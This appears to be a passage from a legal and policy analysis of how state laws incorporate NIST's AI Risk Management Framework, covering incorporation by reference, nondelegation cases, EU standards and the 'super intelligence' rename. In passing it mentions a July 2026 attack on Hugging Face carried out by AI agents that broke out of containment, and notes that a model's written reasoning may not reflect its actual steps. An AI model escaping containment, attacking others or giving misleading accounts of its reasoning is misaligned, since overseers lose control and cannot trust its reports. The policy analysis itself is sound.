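Scholars of regulation have studied the same problem in other industries. Under what they call management-based regulation, the government requires a company to study its own risks and plan for them, but lets the company decide what the plan says. In a 2003 analysis, Cary Coglianese and David Lazer thought this approach could work where companies differ too much for a single rule and regulators have trouble measuring results. AI fits both conditions. But if regulators can't measure results, they will also struggle to tell a good plan from an empty one.

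These rules sometimes change what companies do. Lori Bennear found in 2007 that factories in states requiring pollution prevention plans reduced their toxic releases more than factories elsewhere, even though those states generally did not tell factories how much to cut. However, the factories had to report their releases every year, so anyone could check whether a plan was working. There is no similar figure for how close a company's AI came to helping someone build a weapon.

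NIST acknowledged these limits in 2023. It warned that organizations also need accountability, a suitable culture and the right incentives, and that "use of the AI RMF alone will not lead to these changes." It left it to future evaluations to determine whether the framework makes AI more trustworthy. It also accepted that a risk management framework might not yet be readily applicable where people cannot settle how much risk is tolerable, and catastrophic AI risk is an example.

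The best reply to the critics is that general wording can cover dangers its drafters never imagined. NIST designed the AI RMF "to address new risks as they emerge," and several subcategories do this. One calls for procedures to respond to a previously unknown risk. Another, Map 5.1, has companies estimate the likelihood and size of each impact they identify, using evidence that includes public reports of incidents. Since July 2026, that evidence has included the attack on Hugging Face. A company that now runs similar agents without considering a breakout would find it hard to argue that it had used Map 5.1 properly, even though NIST has not changed the wording.

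A fixed list of risks, by comparison, can become outdated. NIST left speculative risks out of the Profile in 2024, and two years later a company relying only on the Profile's twelve risks could have overlooked AI-automated research.

But general wording covers a new danger only after someone has recognized it, which may be too late if the first incident is a catastrophe. Map 5.1 also calls for documenting a risk, not reducing it. And a broad duty has little effect unless someone with authority can say that a company should have foreseen a particular risk. A judge or an attorney general could do that, but they would have few specific passages in the AI RMF to cite.

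The EU code requires every developer to examine four specified risks and to look for others, which seems better than either approach alone. The four risks set a minimum, and the duty to look further allows for unexpected ones. NIST could add a similar minimum to the AI RMF without first resolving the disagreements that have kept it from setting thresholds. This would at least stop a frontier developer from conforming to the framework while ignoring biological weapons.

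Evidence that is much harder to fake than a policy document would also help. AIUC gives the example of an agent that might issue an unauthorized refund. Under AIUC-1, a company would show how it limited the agent's payment tools and record each use of them, and an outside tester would try to make the agent break the limits.

AIUC's response to *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, a consultation on AI in finance, goes further than the company's own standard. It recommends testing how agents interact with one another and whether staff can actually pause them. It also warns against relying on a model's written reasoning as a record of why it acted, since that reasoning may not reflect the steps the model took. Records of what an agent did, and with whose permission, are more trustworthy. All three recommendations would have been relevant to the July attack.

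### NIST's newer documents

NIST has started to address several of these gaps, mostly in drafts and preliminary reports. Its work on incident management is the most closely related to the July attack. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) announces a report on a May workshop with more than 400 participants. "SI" stands for super intelligence, a term NIST now uses in some places where it used to write "AI". The report covers attacks on SI systems and harm from misuse, malfunction or "unintended actions." It mainly identifies gaps and future work, such as updating NIST's guidelines for responding to cyber incidents and helping model developers prepare for incidents of their own.

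A week later, on November 9, NIST (2026) released a draft classification of attacks on AI agents and ways to limit them. It should help companies stop outsiders from hijacking their agents, but in the July incident the agents themselves were the attackers.

The draft *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025) addresses AI-enabled attacks from the defender's side. It has three parts: securing AI systems, using AI for defense, and thwarting attacks that use AI. A potential victim such as Hugging Face could use the third part, but it does not cover how developers can contain their own agents.

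NIST has also published a report on monitoring AI after release, which found human factors to be the largest blind spot. The reference page *NIST AI 600-1* describes that report and an outline for adapting NIST's catalog of security controls to predictive AI. NIST plans versions for generative AI and agents, but had not scheduled them or announced an agentic counterpart to the Generative AI Profile when the page appeared.

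NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* page links to a concept note for a profile on AI in critical infrastructure, such as power plants. NIST is also revising the framework itself, according to the page.

Choi hoped that NIST would develop benchmarks and test methods, and it has made some progress. *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) reports that the platform will use exclusive data to grade models in selected areas. Exclusive data should make it harder for developers to train their models on the answers. The U.S. AI Safety Institute, which was part of NIST, addressed misuse of the most capable models in an earlier draft, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024).

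| Document | Subject | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| AI 800-1, July 2024 | Misuse of highly capable models | Initial public draft |
| Cyber AI Profile, December 2025 | AI and cybersecurity | Preliminary draft |
| IR 8605A, January 2026 | Security controls for predictive AI | Annotated outline |
| AI 800-4, March 2026 | Monitoring after release | Published report on gaps |
| Critical infrastructure profile, April 2026 | AI in facilities such as power plants | Concept note |
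| IR 8621, November 2026 | Incident management | Published workshop report |
| SP 2400-102, November 2026 | Attacks on AI agents | Initial public draft, open for comment until December 18 |

None of the state laws described so far names any of these documents. The laws that cite NIST's AI guidance name either the AI RMF, as in Montana, or the Generative AI Profile, as in Texas. Both states accept the latest version, but a separate document on a related subject may not count as a new version. Once NIST finishes its critical infrastructure profile, for example, a Montana power company might reasonably treat it as part of the AI RMF. The company could also argue that the law requires it to consider only the main framework, even though the profile would be far more relevant to its work.

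The incident report has a clearer route into law, because California, New York and Illinois can designate federal guidance as a substitute for their own incident-reporting rules. NIST would first have to turn the report's findings into suitable guidance. The outline on security controls could gain force through defense contracts, because it builds on a publication in the SP 800 series, which Congress told the Defense Department to draw on for its AI security framework.

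Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, have tried to make NIST's approach more demanding. In *Actionable Guidance for High-Consequence AI Risk Management*, Barrett, Hendrycks and colleagues (2022) made recommendations on catastrophic risks while NIST was still drafting the AI RMF, but the framework does not address specific catastrophic dangers. Berkeley researchers later published profiles that supplement it for general-purpose AI and AI agents.

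The Berkeley profiles are voluntary, and none of these laws names them. A Texas company could still try to use one for its defense, since the act accepts "another nationally or internationally recognized" risk management framework. It would have to persuade a court that a university's guidance is recognized in this way. A company using ISO/IEC 42001, which is less specific, would have little trouble showing that the standard qualifies.

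## Whether legal reference keeps a framework from changing

Lock-in can have several causes. A law may name an old version of a framework. The framework's author may stop revising it, or revise it to suit a political program. Companies, auditors and insurers may resist a new version because they have spent money on the current one. There is some evidence of each problem, but NIST has kept revising its frameworks after laws cited them.

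### How long a new version takes to count

Even a dynamic reference, which brings in later editions automatically, doesn't guarantee that the text is recent. Ohio's rule gave companies one year to move to version 2.0 of the Cybersecurity Framework, so they could rely on the previous version, published in April 2018, until February 2025. Nearly six of those almost seven years passed before NIST released version 2.0. If NIST published a new edition every quarter, companies under the same one-year rule could never rely on a text more than about 15 months old.

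| Law, contract or standard | Update clause | Time from publication to legal effect |
|---|---|---|
| Ohio's data breach defense | Companies must conform to revised frameworks | One year |
| Colorado's 2024 AI law, now repealed | Latest version of the AI RMF | None, had the law taken effect |
| Colorado's draft AI rules of August 2026 | One dated version of the web accessibility guidelines | However long the state takes to amend its rules |
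| Montana's critical infrastructure law | Latest version of the AI RMF | None |
| Texas's AI law | "Most recent version" of the Generative AI Profile | None |
| Frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois | Each developer reviews its own framework every year | However long the developer takes to adopt the change |
| California's SB 813 | The state reviews its criteria for verifiers "regularly" | No set time |
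| GSA's AI clause | Fifth revision of NIST's security controls | However long GSA takes to amend the clause |
| Defense cybersecurity rules | Revision 2 of SP 800-171 | Two years and seven months so far for Revision 3 |
| AIUC-1 insurance | AIUC reviews its standard every quarter | Probably until the next audit or renewal |

The laws that apply new editions immediately keep their content up to date but are less convenient for companies. A Texas company could substantially comply with the Profile one day and fall short the next because NIST had published a new edition. A grace period prevents this, but six months would usually be enough for a document whose recommendations mostly involve planning and record-keeping.

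### The constitutional objection

State constitutions give the legislature the power to make laws. Legislators who adopt an existing document have at least had the chance to read it. If they also adopt every future edition, an outside body can change the law without a legislative vote. The rule against this is the nondelegation doctrine.

In *Brock v. Superior Court* (1937), California's Supreme Court called it "perfectly valid" to adopt another jurisdiction's existing rules, but added that courts generally considered it unconstitutional to adopt that jurisdiction's future ones, in a passage quoted in *Why Incorporation May Be Unconstitutional* (2013). In 1976 a Michigan appeals court applied the same principle to building codes written by private organizations, which suggests that ISO's standards could face the objection as well as NIST's.

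Nebraska's attorney general and an assistant, Spire and Gates (1987), gave legislators similar advice about a motorcycle helmet bill. The bill cited a federal safety standard "as amended," and they warned that it would be unconstitutional if those words covered later amendments. They wrote that the safest solution was to cite a specific text.

Courts can also uphold a dynamic reference by reading it narrowly. Car dealers challenged a Minnesota Pollution Control Agency rule that adopted California's vehicle emission rules "as amended." In *Minn. Auto. Dealers Ass'n v. Minn. Pollution Control Agency* (2023), the state's court of appeals upheld the rule but read the phrase as covering only "minor housekeeping updates." The agency would need a new rulemaking to adopt major changes. If a court read Texas's AI law this way, the law would automatically include a corrected error in NIST's Profile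 but not a new list of risks.

A Pennsylvania case is more worrying for the AI laws because it concerned wording almost identical to Texas's. The state's workers' compensation law required doctors to rate injuries under "the most recent edition" of a guide from the American Medical Association (AMA). A low rating could limit how long an injured worker received benefits. The guide was in its fourth edition when the legislature passed the law in 1996 and in its sixth when a doctor rated a worker named Mary Ann Protz.

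In *Protz v. Workers' Compensation Appeal Board*, a lower court ordered a new rating under the fourth edition. Pennsylvania's Supreme Court then struck down the whole provision in 2017, because the legislature had given the AMA no policy to follow and had kept no real control over its choices. New Mexico's Supreme Court had rejected a similar challenge in *Madrid v. St. Joseph Hospital* in 1996, so the outcome may depend on the state.

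Either Pennsylvania court's remedy would cause problems for a safe harbor. The lower court's would tie companies to the edition that existed when the legislature acted, and the Supreme Court's would leave them with no defense. When the legislature restored the ratings in 2018, it named the sixth edition and a specific printing, so a doctrine meant to keep lawmaking with legislators led to the kind of reference most likely to go out of date.

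Ohio's defense is probably more vulnerable to this objection than the AI laws are. A new edition of a cybersecurity framework could determine whether a breach victim recovers damages, much as the AMA's guide could determine a worker's benefits. Ohio could answer that its act doesn't force anyone to follow a framework and offers a choice of several. The objection is weaker against Montana's law, which only requires operators to consider the AI RMF.

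No court appears to have ruled on the objection in a case about an AI risk framework, but judges take it seriously. In a case about prison officers' overtime, both sides had looked to federal law to decide what counted as work, and Arizona's Supreme Court told them to address incorporation by reference. The Pacific Legal Foundation, a group that sues to limit government power, argued that Arizona's legislature had never authorized the state agency to adopt federal standards.

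### Europe's dated citations

The European Union avoids much of this problem by having a public body approve each edition. Under the AI Act, a high-risk AI system that conforms to a "harmonized standard" is presumed to meet the legal requirements the standard covers. European standards organizations write these standards at the European Commission's request. The presumption applies only after the Commission cites the standard in the EU's Official Journal, normally by number and year.

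A new edition therefore has no legal effect until the Commission cites it. The Commission can decline to cite a bad edition or cite it with restrictions, and it usually sets a date when the old edition loses its legal effect. This gives the Commission much more control over new editions than Texas or Montana has over NIST's revisions.

Updating a legal reference also takes time. ISO published a new edition of its standard on managing the risks of medical devices in December 2019, but the European Commission did not cite the European version under its current medical device regulation until May 2022. That delay, almost two and a half years, is longer than any grace period in the American laws, though slightly shorter than the Pentagon's delay over SP 800-171 so far.

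A state could copy the useful part of this system without a European-style bureaucracy. New York's S 1169, a bill Fryc describes, would require companies to follow the AI RMF or another standard that the attorney general designates. The attorney general could then approve a better framework within weeks. The bill would work best if it also let the attorney general reject a new edition of the AI RMF.

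### NIST's revision of the AI RMF

The next revision of the AI RMF began when the White House, in its AI Action Plan of July 23, 2025, told NIST to remove references to misinformation; diversity, equity and inclusion; and climate change. NIST confirms on its website that "a revised version is in progress." Its framework pages announce neither a draft nor a release date, although some blogs describe a draft of version 2.0.

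NIST had always planned to update the framework. It called the first edition a "living document" and expected to formally review it, with input from the AI community, no later than 2028. The Action Plan moved the update earlier and specified subjects for NIST to delete, but it didn't specify any new risks to cover.

NIST says the first edition took 18 months and involved more than 240 organizations. At the same pace, a revision started in July 2025 would be ready in about January 2027. Deleting a few passages should take less time than writing a framework, so either NIST is making broader changes or the work has not been a priority.

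The ordered deletions would require NIST to rewrite or remove Govern 3, one of the AI RMF's 19 categories, which calls on organizations to prioritize workforce diversity, equity, inclusion and accessibility in managing AI risk. Misinformation appears mainly in the Generative AI Profile, under information integrity, one of the Profile's twelve risks. The Action Plan's instruction refers to the AI RMF, and NIST has not said whether it will also revise the Profile.

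If NIST removes misinformation from the Profile, the change will reach Texas immediately. A company there could substantially comply with the new Profile without considering misinformation, even though the Profile listed it when Texas legislators passed the law. A static reference would have preserved the old text. A dynamic reference keeps state law current as NIST adds new dangers, but it also allows a president to remove old ones from that law.

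For advanced AI, the deletions matter little because they don't concern weapons, cyberattacks or systems that escape control, and the AI RMF already had few specific provisions on those dangers. The greater risk is that NIST spends its time on the president's priorities and leaves those gaps unfilled.

NIST's priorities appear to have changed. The Biden administration had it create a consortium on AI safety, which began in 2024 with about 200 industry partners. The National (2026) reports that NIST has since renamed the group and shifted its focus to "AI innovation and adoption," citing the need to carry out the Action Plan. The group still has six teams working on AI measurement and evaluation, whose work could eventually supply the tests that the AI RMF lacks.

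A March 2026 presentation by NIST (2026) lists five areas of focus for its Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the successor to the U.S. AI Safety Institute. They are adoption in the American economy, foreign adoption of American AI, competition with China, secure deployment, and protecting American AI from adversaries. Secure deployment could include some work on dangerous models. But NIST's Information Technology Laboratory, which is separate from the center, leads the AI RMF, so the center's progress would not automatically appear in the document that state laws cite.

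### From "artificial intelligence" to "super intelligence"

On September 29, 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence," or SI, in their new documents. *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* (Wiley, 2026) explains that existing laws, regulations, contracts and other documents keep their wording. The order also uses the existing legal definition of AI, which covers ordinary prediction software as well as the most capable models, so for now the new term does not change which systems federal law covers.

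NIST soon announced that it was updating its communications. Its November bulletin on incident management and its draft on attacks against AI agents both use "SI." The change has left some documents with two names. NIST's *Cyber SI Profile* page, for instance, offers a draft with "Cyber AI Profile" still in its title, and the page uses "Generative SI" for chatbots and image generators.

Other agencies have been inconsistent too. *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) reports that half of the 12 projects in an Energy Department announcement about "Super Intelligence" had "AI" in their names. California Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to keep using "artificial intelligence" whatever the federal government does.

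This could affect the AI RMF because its next edition will be a new federal document. NIST might call it the "Super Intelligence Risk Management Framework," or it might keep the old name because Congress called for a framework on "artificial intelligence." If the name changes, state laws that cite the framework by its current title would not name the new edition.

| What NIST does | Static reference, as in GSA's clause | Dynamic reference, as in Ohio | Dynamic reference with an open alternative, as in Texas |
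|---|---|---|---|
| Publishes a new edition under the same title | The old edition still applies | Companies have a year to conform | The new edition applies immediately |
| Publishes a new edition under a different title | The old edition still applies | A court would have to decide whether it is a revision | Same question, but the new document could also qualify as a "recognized" framework |
| Withdraws the document without replacing it | The old text probably still applies | Companies can use another framework on the list | Companies can use another recognized framework |

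A court would probably treat a renamed edition as a revision if NIST described it as one and most of the content was the same. Nobody would gain much if a framework lost its legal force because one word in its title changed. NIST could remove nearly all doubt by stating in the new edition which document it replaces.

Withdrawal is harder, because "most recent version" could mean the last edition NIST published or the current edition, and after a withdrawal there would be no current edition. The Arizona Attorney General's *State Fire Marshal’s Adoption of National Fire Protection Association Code* responds to a legislator who raised a similar problem, asking what would happen to a fireworks law if the publication status of the code it named changed. A static reference is safer here, since the legislature has adopted a particular text that people can still read after its publisher withdraws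 it.

A new definition would cause more trouble than a new title. Trump's order also calls for proposed legislation to define super intelligence and possibly change the legal definition of AI. If Congress limited the new term to the most capable models, NIST might write its next framework for those models alone. That could help with catastrophic risks, but the framework would no longer fit the simple software an employer uses to screen résumés. Wiley warns more generally that federal terms could diverge from those in state laws, international standards and companies' compliance programs.

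Congress may not accept the change. Giella reports that Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, promised that from next year Congress would use "SI" only for language models at or near superhuman ability. Until Congress acts, the confusion should mostly waste companies' and lawyers' time.

### When everyone has paid for the current version

A company that has trained its staff, rewritten its policies and passed an audit under one edition of a framework has reason to dislike a new one. Auditors also have to learn the new text. An insurer that changes its application form can no longer easily compare this year's answers with last year's claims.

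Economists have studied how such investments can keep an outdated standard in use. In a 1985 paper, Joseph Farrell and Garth Saloner considered companies that would benefit from a new standard only if others adopted it too. Even if all of them would be better off switching, each may wait because it isn't sure the others will follow, a problem they called "excess inertia." If the companies knew one another's preferences, they would switch.

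The most famous supposed example is the QWERTY keyboard. The economic historian Paul David argued in 1985 that typists' investment in learning it had kept better layouts from succeeding. Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis replied in 1990 that the evidence for a better layout was poor. Similarly, anyone who blames inertia for the survival of an old AI framework has to show that a better one was available.

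The AI RMF should be less prone to excess inertia than a keyboard or a computer format, because a company can follow a new edition without waiting for others to do so. NIST also publishes crosswalks, which match the framework's provisions with those of other documents and make it easier to switch. ISO/IEC 42001 is more vulnerable, because a certificate under a new edition is worth little until auditors can issue it and customers ask for it.

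Ohio's data breach law gives companies less time to adopt a new edition of ISO/IEC 27001, the main international standard for information security, than the certification system does. A new edition came out in October 2022, nine years after the previous one, and certified companies had until October 31, 2025, to switch. Ohio's law accepts the same family of standards but gives companies only one year. From late 2023, an Ohio company could therefore hold a valid certificate under the 2013 edition and still lose its legal defense because it followed an outdated edition.

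The Pentagon, by contrast, froze SP 800-171 at Revision 2. The freeze is the best American evidence that investment in a current text can delay the switch to a new one, although the Pentagon also had other reasons for it.

Companies might also weaken a revision before NIST publishes it, which is harder to see. When a framework has no legal force, a company that dislikes a proposed test can ignore it. If the framework supports a legal defense, the company could lose a lawsuit because it failed the test. It then has a much stronger reason to argue for vague wording, and it can do so through NIST's open process.

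There is no good evidence yet that this has happened to the AI RMF. NIST published the feedback on the first edition, most of which it received before any state had written the framework into law. If it also publishes the feedback on the revision, researchers could check whether companies have become more opposed to thresholds and whether NIST removed any after they objected.

### Why lock-in may not happen

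NIST has repeatedly revised documents after they gained legal force, which is the best evidence against lock-in. Ohio named the Cybersecurity Framework in its 2018 act. In 2024 NIST replaced the framework with version 2.0, which added a governance function and was written for all kinds of organizations, whereas the original had focused on critical infrastructure. NIST also revised its Privacy Framework after Tennessee's legislature had named it, and revised SP 800-171 while thousands of defense contracts depended on it.

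NIST took about four years to move from version 1.0 of the Cybersecurity Framework to version 1.1, and almost six more to reach version 2.0. The longer wait may be explained by the size of the revision, which was much larger for version 2.0. Two intervals are also far too few to show that Ohio's law and the laws modeled on it slowed NIST down.

Texas and Montana also accept other recognized frameworks, including ones their legislators don't know about. If NIST stopped work on the AI RMF, companies there could switch to a better one without waiting for their legislatures to act.

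Several bills on frontier models go further. Fryc notes that they refer to national and international standards and "industry-consensus best practices" rather than to a named document. Two of the Illinois bills, SB 3312 and HB 4799, would also require lawmakers and agencies to consider such standards when amending the law or writing rules under it. This wording can't go out of date the way an edition number can, but if the industry moves slowly, its consensus could still lag well behind the best available safety practices.

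Open wording helps a company that wants to adopt a better framework, but it does not require any company to do so and may even let one keep an old framework. In the Texas law, the words "most recent version" apply to the Generative AI Profile but not to the alternative, "another" recognized framework. A company could therefore argue that AI RMF 1.0 remained a recognized framework after NIST had replaced it, particularly if many other companies still used it. A judge might reject that argument as contrary to the law's purpose.

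New frameworks also face a disadvantage, because a court needs some evidence that a framework is recognized. ISO/IEC 42001 can easily meet that test, but a demanding new standard for containing AI agents, even one written by the best experts, might not meet it until enough companies had adopted it without any legal reward. An official list, like the one New York's bill would allow, could solve this by recognizing a framework before it is widely adopted.

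Lock-in also cannot explain why the AI RMF sets no firm limits on dangerous systems. NIST published the framework without them in January 2023, more than a year before Colorado passed the first broad state AI law to cite it.
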